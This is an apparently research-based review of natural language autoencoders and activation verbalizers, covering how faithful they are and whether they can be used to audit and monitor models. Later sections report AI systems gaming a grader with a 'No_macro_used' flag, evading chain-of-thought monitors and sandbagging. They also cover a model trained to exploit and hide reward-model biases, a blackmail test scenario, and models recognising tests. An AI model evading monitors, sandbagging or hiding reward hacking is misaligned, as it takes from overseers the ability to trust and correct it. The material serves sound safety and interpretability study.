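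Subtraction isn't always necessary. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied unchanged verbalizers directly to the activations of 12 Taboo models. Their output contained the model's secret word at 14–27% of token positions, and another Taboo model's word at no more than 2.8%. The system text and user message were identical for all Taboo versions of the same base model, so they could not have revealed the word.

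### The part of an activation that words can reach

Even a perfect verbalizer might miss information that is hard to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, measures how much of an activation the model can readily report. It introduced the Jacobian lens, which assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction, and it approximates an activation as a sum of up to about 25 of these directions. This part of the activation, called the J-space, never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, and typically for only 6–7% in vectors that represent a single concept, but it had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. When the researchers swapped the J-space part of the concept for another item's, the new item was among the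 model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remaining 93% at equal strength. The model still uses that remainder for other tasks. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed which language the model said a passage was in, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

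This can be true even though NLAs rebuild far more than a tenth of the variance from words, with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The figures come from different models and calculations. Also, a reconstructor that reads "Spanish text" can fill in everything that usually accompanies Spanish text, including grammatical details that the description never mentions. The FVE therefore measures how much someone who knows the target model well could infer from the description, which may be much more than the description contains.

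Because the Jacobian lens scores only single tokens, it can also miss part of a longer concept. Gong and colleagues give the example of a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. The answer is "event horizon", and to get there a model should first identify the object as a black hole. The lens shows "black" in eighth place, which could equally well belong to black coffee. Their method, Concept Lens, recovers the whole phrase without training a verbalizer:

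1. It takes high-ranking tokens from the lens, such as "black", and has the model complete each one into a phrase, with the original prompt in view.
2. It places each candidate phrase in a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris.
3. It averages the activations from the sentence about Paris and subtracts their usual values. Since the phrase is the only thing that varies, what remains should represent the phrase.
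4. It translates this vector to the layer under study and ranks the phrases, together with all single tokens, by how closely they match the original activation.

Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 prompts that each imply an unstated concept of several tokens, using five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The concept ranked in the top ten at some layer in 37% of cases with the Jacobian lens, and in 55% with a newer variant that works better at early layers. A method that chooses from a fixed list of 38,400 concepts succeeded in 22% of cases, mainly because the list contained only about a quarter of the answers. Concept Lens's main difficulty is also finding candidates. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten in 80–99% of cases, depending on the model and the lens.

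The vectors also affect what the model does. Replacing one concept's vector with another's brought the answer that fits the new concept into the model's top ten in 28–61% of trials, compared with less than 5% for random directions. In another example, a model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both a consistent puzzle and one that contradicts itself, but Concept Lens ranked "youngest person" highly for the first and "contradiction between the statements" highly for the second.

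Because the model completes the candidates with the original prompt in its context, it could produce "black hole" by solving the riddle again, even if the activation didn't contain it. The ranking partly guards against this, since the preferred concept changed when Gong and colleagues kept the same candidates and changed only the activation.

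## Whether the description comes from the activation or from the describer

Like Concept Lens, a trained verbalizer may work out an answer itself instead of reading it from the activation, because it is a complete language model with its own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer more than an activation encodes, and that there is no way to tell which part of an activation led to a given statement.

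Many tests can't distinguish information in the activation from information the verbalizer adds. Suppose a model reads a sentence about Japan, and a verbalizer that receives one of the model's activations correctly names the yen when asked about the currency. The activation may have encoded "yen", or it may have encoded only "Japan" and the verbalizer supplied the rest. Anyone who had read the sentence could give the same answer without looking inside the model, so the answer isn't evidence of what the model computed.

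### Benchmarks that don't need activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if it can be obtained from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested whether a benchmark from earlier work on verbalizers requires such information. Its questions ask for a fact about something in the input, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They compared two verbalizers with a baseline that received the input text and the question, but no activations. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

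| Method | What it receives | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | Activations of every input token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | Activation of one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Baseline | The input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither verbalizer beat the baseline on average. Patchscopes did badly even though the scoring favoured it. The researchers inserted the activation at every layer in turn and gave Patchscopes credit if any of the outputs contained the correct answer.

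Li and colleagues then tested whether a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the input and answering from it. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations at layer 15, and gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model. With the activations of every token, this two-step method also averaged 0.64. With a single token's activation, it matched Patchscopes on about half of the categories. Because LatentQA and the two-step method do equally well on this benchmark, it can't show whether LatentQA works by reconstructing the input.

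### Facts that only one model knows

A stricter test needs facts that the target model knows, but that neither the input nor the verbalizer could supply. Li and colleagues therefore invented people with six attributes each, including a country of origin and a favourite food, and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies and interviews. The verbalizer had no such training. There were three versions of the data:

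| Version | How the attributes relate to the names | LatentQA's accuracy on country | Baseline's accuracy on country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | They fit what the name suggests | 72% | 36% |
| Shuffled | They are reassigned at random | 3% | 2% |
| Fantasy | Names and attributes are both made up | 0% | 0% |

LatentQA was accurate on the original version, where a model can often guess a country from a name, but its accuracy collapsed when the attributes were shuffled so that names no longer predicted them. When the verbalizer received activations from the model trained on shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that model had learned, so it was mostly answering from its own associations with the names rather than reading the target's knowledge.

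The score of zero on the fantasy version is less informative, because the verbalizer would have had to produce invented answers it had never seen. The shuffled version is a fairer test because its answers are ordinary words.

Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case. They trained a verbalizer on the fantasy people and gave it activations from a model that had not been trained on them. A faithful verbalizer should score zero. Averaged over the six attributes, LatentQA scored 27% and Patchscopes 37%. When the target model had been trained on these people, the averages were 24% and 35% (all four calculated here from the published scores). Training the target model on these people therefore made no visible difference to the answers.

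Part of the failure may come from the activations, however. A linear probe trained to read the same attributes averaged only about 25% accuracy, while random guessing would score at least 10% because each attribute had at most ten possible answers. The experiments also used only 8-billion-parameter models and activations from the first 15 layers.

The Taboo experiments show that verbalizers can convey privileged information in at least some cases, since they named secret words that appeared nowhere in the prompt. But each model in those experiments had learned one ordinary word that was relevant to every conversation. Recovering one fact about one of many people is much harder, so success at Taboo is weak evidence that a verbalizer can do it.

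### What natural language autoencoders make up

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied confabulation by checking claims against the input. They ran the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the checkable claims from each description. Haiku then judged whether the text supported each claim and how specific the claim was. They describe Haiku's judgements as generally reliable, with some mistakes.

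Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about its details. For a text about Korean historical records, a thematic claim might be that it concerns records of the Joseon dynasty. A more specific claim would be that it mentions a historical figure named Jungjong, and the most specific claims include supposed quotations.

False claims were usually related to the text. In the Korean example, the description included a false claim that the text refers to "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean title of the dynasty's official annals. A verbalizer could easily have added this title from the topic alone. But the annals were probably also in the target model's training data, and the model may have represented them while processing the text. Checking a claim against the text can't show whether it came from the activation or the verbalizer, because a claim that is false of the text may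 still be true of the activation.

Repetition is another sign of reliability. Claims made at the last token of a text were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the descriptions of the nine tokens before it. This check works if the verbalizer invents different details each time, but it would miss a habitual mistake, such as mentioning "book" for nearly every Taboo model.

The reconstructor offers a third check. If a claim reflects something in the activation, deleting it from the description should make the rebuilt activation less accurate. On average, deleting true claims reduced accuracy more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text reduced it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Results for individual texts were so noisy that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

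The rate of false claims stayed substantial and roughly flat throughout training, although training might be expected to lower it if true claims help reconstruction more. The researchers therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and give little weight to isolated details. All of this evidence concerns claims about the input, so it doesn't provide an error rate for claims about what the model is thinking.

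### Private codes and copied text

There are two ways to get a low reconstruction error without describing the activation. The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, in which certain words or their order carry information that a human reader would miss. Or the verbalizer could copy the input, and the reconstructor could recompute the activation from it.

To look for a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the form of the descriptions while keeping their meaning. They shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French, then measured how well the reconstructor could rebuild the activations. A code that depended on exact wording or order should have stopped working. All three changes caused only small drops in FVE, and the drops didn't grow over training.

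Removing contradictions from the descriptions did much more damage, and so did condensing the descriptions to two or three sentences. Both changes also removed information, so the researchers don't count the damage as clear evidence of a code.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* ran a similar test on a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. It measured damage on a scale where 0 means no change to the rebuilt activation and 1 means as much change as swapping in the description of a different conversation. A paraphrase by a model that had not trained with the NLA typically caused damage of 0.02, while shuffling the individual words caused 0.15. The pair therefore relies somewhat on word order, as any reader of English does, but hardly on particular words. However, 5% of paraphrases caused damage above 0.25, and a person reading them couldn't tell which ones. The paraphrasing model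 also came from the Qwen family, so its wording could share some patterns with the NLA's.

A length limit prevents the descriptions from copying the whole input, though they sometimes quote full sentences from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that, with limited space, describing the model's processing may help reconstruction more than quoting the input does, but they expect that enough further training could lead to more copying.

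Even without copying, a description may be little more than a summary of the input. According to the monitorability paper, Audrey Anurin found in a 2026 forum post that public NLAs mostly summarize and rely heavily on made-up quotations. One model's reconstructor could still use descriptions written for another model's activations, although the switch lost the equivalent of 20–60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of the descriptions' content must therefore be about the text, which is the same for both models, rather than the workings of one model.

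### Implausible descriptions that still work

Paraphrasing or translating a description can reveal a code in its wording, but not one in its claims. If the verbalizer always mentioned a shipwreck when the text was about tax law, the reconstructor could learn that association, which would survive translation into French.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, replaced the Claude-written summaries used for the warm start with entirely implausible statements. After the full training, 99.3% of the statements from the resulting natural language autoencoder (NLA) were still implausible, yet it rebuilt activations nearly as well as an ordinary NLA.

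*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* gives more of their figures, which come from a language model that judged whether each claim was plausible:

| Starting descriptions | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Implausible | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

Reconstruction therefore barely favours plausible descriptions over implausible ones. Reinforcement learning slightly improved the implausible NLA but made the ordinary one much worse.

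The 7.6% is surprisingly low for an ordinary NLA, given that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found most claims at least somewhat related to the text and saw no decline during training. The difference may be because Qwen2.5-7B is much smaller than Claude Opus 4.6, or because the judge was stricter. The comparison between the two NLAs is more trustworthy than either percentage. It shows that an ordinary NLA's readability comes largely from its starting descriptions, and that errors in those descriptions would barely affect FVE.

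### Identifying a state without explaining it

Two papers from October 2026 argue that this weakness follows from the training objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* distinguishes the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains what the activation does. In its example, a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the description explains this as the model deciding to soften bad news.

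The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the explanation wouldn't change the score. The score depends on the rebuilt activation, so replacing the explanation with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would matter only if the new words changed that activation.

The paper interprets the deletion experiment the same way. Related false claims help reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to closeness of topic. True claims may help the most only because they are closest to the text.

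Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that explanatory words do matter. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a line of code that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. It never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers edited the descriptions at one token to say that even numbers are penalised, then steered the model as in the rhyme experiment. Opus then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector.

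This is better evidence than the change from "rabbit" to "mouse", where the edit might just have made the model more likely to write "mouse". Here the researchers changed only the claim about the reward, and the model's choice of number changed accordingly. But small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The critics accept that the edited state influences the choice, but object that the steering vector may act like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The result would then show only that the reconstructor can turn a statement into an activation that affects the model's behaviour, not that the original description captured a belief. They propose using the same technique as a routine check. If editing an explanation doesn't change the rebuilt activation, the reconstruction score doesn't support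 that explanation. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two rebuilt activations and see whether it behaves as the explanation predicts.

### Ruling out a false account

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests a similar argument. Training only measures whether an activation can be reconstructed from its description. Someone monitoring a model has to decide whether a particular description is true, which means ruling out false descriptions of the same activation.

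The experiment used the Qwen2.5-7B NLA on real user conversations. The NLA's own reconstructor stood in for a human monitor and rebuilt an activation from each candidate description. The monitor's choice was the candidate whose rebuilt activation was closer in direction to the real one. This monitor has two advantages over a person: it was trained with the verbalizer, and it can compare its results with the real activation.

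When the alternatives were descriptions of other conversations, the NLA's own description won all 320 comparisons. In the harder test, the alternatives were copies of the description with one claim changed, such as "trademark compliance" to "copyright compliance". The original won only 60% of these comparisons, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

The size of the errors helps explain this. The rebuilt activation already missed the real one by about 22 degrees, and changing one claim barely affected that:

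| Change to the description | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false, almost all wording kept | 0.06 degrees |
| Light paraphrase, all claims kept | 1.78 degrees |
| Description of another conversation | 23.86 degrees |

The reconstructor penalised a faithful paraphrase about 30 times as much as a false claim worded almost like the original. A monitor that relied on it could easily reject a true description and accept a false one.

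However, the 60% probably understates how well the method recognises true claims. The experiment assumes that the NLA's original description is true, but NLAs make many false claims. If the original claim was false, changing it replaces one falsehood with another, and the original should win about half the time. For instance, if half of the original claims were false, a 60% success rate overall would correspond to about 70% for the true ones. The experiment covers just one small NLA, and its harder test uses only 35 conversations.

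All the changed claims were about the conversation, so a monitor could have checked them by reading it. The paper doesn't report tests of claims about the model's plans or intentions. As a remedy, it suggests training NLAs to produce true accounts rather than similar false ones.

### Reading before answering

The question can also mislead an activation oracle. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

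*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026) uses separate models to read an activation and to answer questions. The first model, the inverter, reconstructs a text from its last token's activation, without access to any question. The second model answers questions from the reconstruction alone. A reader can check whether the reconstruction supports the answer.

The inverter first learns by ordinary reconstruction on about 166,000 texts of up to 64 tokens. Zhao and colleagues then sample eight reconstructions for each activation and score them:

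R = 0.35 G + 0.35 D + 0.30 A

Here G measures whether the reconstruction supports a correct answer about the main point, D does the same for a question about a detail, and A measures how much the names and numbers overlap with those in the original. Preference training makes the higher-scoring reconstructions more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the average score on the two kinds of question rose from 0.46 to 0.61 after four rounds. The best question-trained verbalizer scored 0.49. Part of the gain may come from the grading, because Qwen3-32B provided both the training rewards and the test scores. The reconstructions also became more repetitive. In 28% of them, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats.

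The clearest effect on hallucination comes from 250 short clinical summaries, a type of text that was not in the training data:

| Method | Invented patient name | Correct name | Correct sex | Correct additional finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three question-trained verbalizers | 87–99% | 1–9% | 99–100% | 1–4% |
| Inverter before preference training | 6% | 0% | 96% | 11% |
| Inverter after four rounds | 10% | 3% | 70% | 12% |
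| Answering with no information | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The inverter invents far fewer names, but it almost never recovers the right one. It usually leaves the name out, which is much safer than making one up. This is probably because the two steps are separate, so a model answering from a text that contains no name can say that the name is missing. Preference training can't be the reason, because the rate of invention was already 6% before it and rose slightly afterwards.

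The inverter can also leave out information that the activation contains. The question-trained verbalizers almost always identified the patient's sex, so the activation must contain it, but after preference training the inverter identified it no better than a model with no information.

The method also doesn't solve the problem that Li and colleagues raised, because the inverter, like PastLens, learns to reproduce only text that the model has read. Given an activation from the Dallas prompt, a perfect inverter would return the prompt, which doesn't contain "Texas".

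## Auditing and monitoring models with decoded text

A decoder that sometimes produces false descriptions can still help an auditor, someone who investigates a model for dangerous tendencies before its developer releases it. The auditor can treat a description as a lead and check it another way. Errors are a bigger problem for monitoring, where software tracks a model in use and may have to act before anyone can check the description.

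Auditors currently rely mostly on what a model writes, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the chain of thought has become harder to monitor. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. These findings come largely from adversarial tests, and OpenAI also found that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

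Anthropic already uses natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to audit and monitor models. In one training task, its model Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script without macros. It used a macro anyway and added a line that set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's descriptions referred to this line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's written output never mentioned one.

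### Recognising a test without mentioning it

A safety test is only informative if the model behaves as it would in real use, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to, and it never mentioned a test in its reasoning. But an NLA description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

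A single description is weak evidence, because NLAs invent so many details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore measured how often such descriptions occur:

1. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out its commands to other software.
2. The NLA described the activation at each token.
3. A language model judged whether each description referred to a test or benchmark, as opposed to just describing the format of the task. It agreed with the researchers' own judgements on 97% of 186 descriptions.
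4. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions qualified.

They applied this measure to seven tests of alignment and nine of capabilities, with transcripts of real use as controls. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% rate as an approximate noise floor. Measured awareness was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

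The noise floor is uncertain because 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14% (a 95% interval calculated for this report). An evaluation just above 5% may therefore be no different from the coding control, but 26% is clearly above this range.

The percentages also depend heavily on the choice of 50 tokens. If each description independently has a probability p of mentioning a test, the share of transcripts flagged is

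1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

This comes to 5% when p is 0.1% and 26% when p is 0.6%. The result for SWE-bench Verified could therefore come from about one description in 170. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their measure isn't calibrated, so a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using it only to compare evaluations or conditions.

Two experiments tested whether the measure responds to the model's internal state by trying to change that state. The first used steering, based on the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. Adding this difference at every layer raised measured awareness on all six evaluations tested, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness. In the second experiment, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example,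 a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several of the differences were within noise.

Both results have simpler explanations. Steering adds a direction associated with testing to the activations that the NLA reads, so the NLA may only be describing what the researchers added. Rewriting a prompt changes the text as well as the model's state, and a summary of the new text would be less likely to mention a benchmark. The effect of subtracting the direction is harder to explain in this way, because it suggests that the descriptions normally depend on something in the unaltered activations. Together, the results are good evidence that Opus 4.6 represents some situations as tests without mentioning it, but they don't show how much this changes what the model does.

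The blackmail test is the main evidence against the method. It was the only evaluation where the model openly mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts, so it is the only one where the model's own words provide a substantial check on the descriptions. The NLA measure was lower there than the rate of open mentions, partly because a sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss a short remark. But the descriptions didn't mention a test even at tokens right next to such remarks. The researchers leave the mismatch to future work.

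Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test would take less compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the question gives the model a chance to piece together clues it hadn't combined at the time, and that a deceptive model might lie. They accept that linear probes might also work, and a probe would take far less compute to run.

### The audit of a model with a hidden objective

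Nobody knows for certain whether Opus 4.6 recognised a given test. In another experiment, the researchers knew what the model was hiding because Anthropic had trained it to hide it. Anthropic first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

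The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the modified model, and the researchers varied which other tools it had. To succeed, it had to notice the odd behaviours and establish that the model knew about them as biases of reward models.

In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded using a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into components from a fixed, learned list. This worked only when the autoencoder's training data included the documents about the Oxford study, so it may have helped the agents by letting them search for incriminating documents. Such a search would be little help in a real audit if the documents were rare or if no particular document had caused the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their NLA and sparse autoencoder only on generic text.

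| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the NLA | Effect of the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without it | No reliable gain |
| Data from both stages | Higher win rate | No reliable gain |
| First-stage data only | No gain, because search alone works well | No reliable gain |

In a typical success without access to training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The NLA helped agents connect a behaviour to its cause, but it didn't help them find significantly more odd behaviours.

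A success rate of 12–15% is low but could still be useful. If runs are independent, a developer would need about 15 to 19 of them for a 90% chance of at least one success (calculated here), and would then have to identify the correct report among the wrong ones.

The result also depends on choosing the right layer. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a component for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through produced text that mentioned specific biases but never reward models. An auditor who didn't already know the secret wouldn't have this guidance and might choose the wrong layer.

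The verbalizer also complicates the result because it started as a copy of the modified Haiku. Its training data for describing activations didn't include the Oxford documents, but its weights already contained what Haiku had learned from them. It may therefore have used its own knowledge to recognise the chocolate as a reward-model bias, even if the activation encoded only chocolate. This is compatible with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' interpretation that NLA training brought out the modified model's latent knowledge. Whether the knowledge came from the activation or the verbalizer hardly matters to an auditor who just needs a lead, since a developer could also start from a copy of the model under audit, but it does matter for the claim that the model was representing reward models while it wrote the recipe. To test that claim, the researchers could train an NLA on the original Haiku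 and apply it unchanged to the modified one, as *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* did with the Taboo models.

### From a strange reply to its training data

In the most convincing case so far, researchers investigated a real fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even at points in the prompt before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

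Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the descriptions mentioned the reply's language well before the model started writing the reply, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. An NLA that mentioned foreign languages at random would not produce this pattern.

The model seemed to have learned to look for hints about a user's "real" native language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

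This is strong support for the descriptions because the guess was about something outside them and could have been wrong. Bad training data is an obvious possible cause of a fault like this, so engineers might have found the examples without the descriptions. But they knew from the descriptions what kind of bad data to look for.

A second case from the same audit shows why this kind of confirmation matters. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on its own answer. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each component contributes to an output, confirmed this.

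The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and wasn't planning to deceive anyone. The attribution graphs support the explanation of the arithmetic, but the conclusion about deception still depends on the descriptions.

### Tests with known answers

Case studies tend to feature successes, so they can't show how often a method works. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing built three tests that resemble audit questions but have checkable answers, all using the small open model Qwen3-8B.

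The first is about latent knowledge, which a model has but can't or won't report. The researchers collected blog posts, extracts from old books and English essays by writers with nine different native languages. Using 32 different wordings, they asked Qwen for the blogger's age group, the period of the book or the essay writer's native language. Qwen read either the text itself or only NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random tokens. For almost every wording, it was more accurate with the descriptions.

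This would be privileged information by Li and colleagues' definition, because the activations provided something that prompting Qwen did not. But Claude Opus 4.8, a larger model, was generally much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text. An auditor with access to a stronger model might therefore learn more from the text than from Qwen's activations.

The second test is to determine why a model made a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the correct option, followed by one with the square next to a wrong option. They then removed the misleading square. The hint had influenced Qwen if it switched to the correct answer, but not if it gave the same wrong answer. A judge had to use a description of the activation at the last square to determine which had happened. This is harder than determining whether the square marks the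 correct answer, which is a fact about the text.

In the third test, Qwen had to look something up with a broken tool. The researchers kept only tasks in which it reliably made up a result without admitting it. They then checked whether descriptions of the invented passage showed that Qwen represented it as false, as in the phrase "mock license records". The false-positive rate on honest transcripts was about 1%, but the results varied too much between training runs to compare different NLAs.

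### Predicting the effect of an edit

The test with the misleading hint checks one kind of edit to one kind of prompt. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests much more broadly, using mistakes and oddities that occur naturally in real conversations. In one conversation, a user gave the open model Gemma-3-27B a function called randomNum(max, min) and asked about the code. Called with 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it gave the wrong range in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had misled it.

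The researchers used an agent to find thousands of such behaviours and test possible causes by editing the prompts. They then gave a second agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was 15 points or less. The edits without an effect were hard to dismiss, because the first agent had thought each one promising enough to test.

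Some versions of the second agent could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved on reading the transcript alone, for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when Karvonen and colleagues replaced Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and when they used Claude Fable 5 to improve the prompts and settings for each tool overnight.

The tools' outputs changed the agents' predictions, sometimes for the better, but other outputs missed the relevant information or misled the agents. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly described a causal link between the feature and the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

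The same tools help in the audit of the modified Haiku but not here, possibly because of where the answer can be found. In the audit, the secret was in the model's weights and appeared nowhere in the conversation. Here, every edit is to a prompt that the predicting agent can read. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues that a monitor with access to activations can outperform one that reads the transcript, but only on content absent from the conversation, such as secrets from fine-tuning.

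That argument fits both results, but Qwen's latent knowledge is an exception, because the essays contained clues to the writer's native language that Qwen couldn't report. The reader's strength therefore seems to matter too. The predicting agents were much stronger than the models they studied. An auditor weaker than the model it audits might benefit more from the descriptions. This may become the more important case, but these experiments don't test it.

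Karvonen and colleagues also point out that their test is only a proxy, because anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt instead. Still, an explanation should normally help predict what would happen if its supposed cause were absent. By that standard, none of these tools explained the models' behaviour any better than the transcript did.

### A better recipe and its limits

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to make the descriptions more informative and more accurate. A standard NLA reads one layer at one token, but information can be easier to find elsewhere. For six of the Taboo models, for example, the secret word was easier to recover from an early layer than from layer 24, where the NLA had been trained. They made three changes:

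- **More layers.** The verbalizer receives the activations from 28 layers, although the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24.
- **Earlier tokens.** The verbalizer also receives a weighted average of the activations at all earlier tokens. The weights are learned and favour tokens that are relevant to the current one.
- **A reward for true claims.** In the last 50 of 550 rounds of training, Claude Opus gives each description a score s from 1 to 9 for accuracy, and β(s − 5)/4 is added to the reconstruction reward. With β set to 0.0213, this accounts for roughly half of the variation in the reward.

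The new recipe did better on most tests, but not on the hint test or the one about bloggers' ages. The reward substantially increased the share of true claims about the text, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean language event that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA's description included false links to Berkeley and to a university in Chicago. The description from the NLA trained with the reward throughout had no such error, but mentioned only an academic event on Korean language or culture.

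The scoring instructions also give no credit or penalty for claims that can't be checked, including those about the model's inner state. The reward therefore makes descriptions more accurate about the text, which an auditor can read anyway. It is unknown whether this accuracy carries over to claims about plans or motives.

In another experiment, the verbalizer received the separate activations of 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions then copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. Copying is an efficient way to help the reconstructor. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the full NLA.

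More training didn't always help either. Scores on every test improved greatly in the first 100 rounds. After that, recovery of secret words continued to improve for most of training, while scores on the hint test and on bloggers' ages stayed flat. Scores fell on the test on the period of books and on one that checked whether descriptions mention a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen solved without written working. The reconstruction reward rose throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the NLA gradually replaces information useful to an auditor with information more useful for reconstruction. If so, a developer can't use the reconstruction reward alone to decide when to stop training.

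One suggested explanation for the tests that stayed flat is that the activations may not contain much more information. The result from Karvonen and colleagues is cited as a reason to think that activations may hold little about what a model would do under a different prompt.

### The cost of reading a long transcript

Each description from the Claude NLAs is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit at around this length, and production audits often involve longer transcripts. The study of evaluation awareness therefore sampled only 50 tokens per transcript, which risked missing the important ones.

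One way to reduce the cost is to average the activations of several neighbouring tokens and describe the average. For a window of w tokens, Bazzani and Mossing use

h̄ = (1/w) (h₁/|h₁| + h₂/|h₂| + … + h_w/|h_w|)

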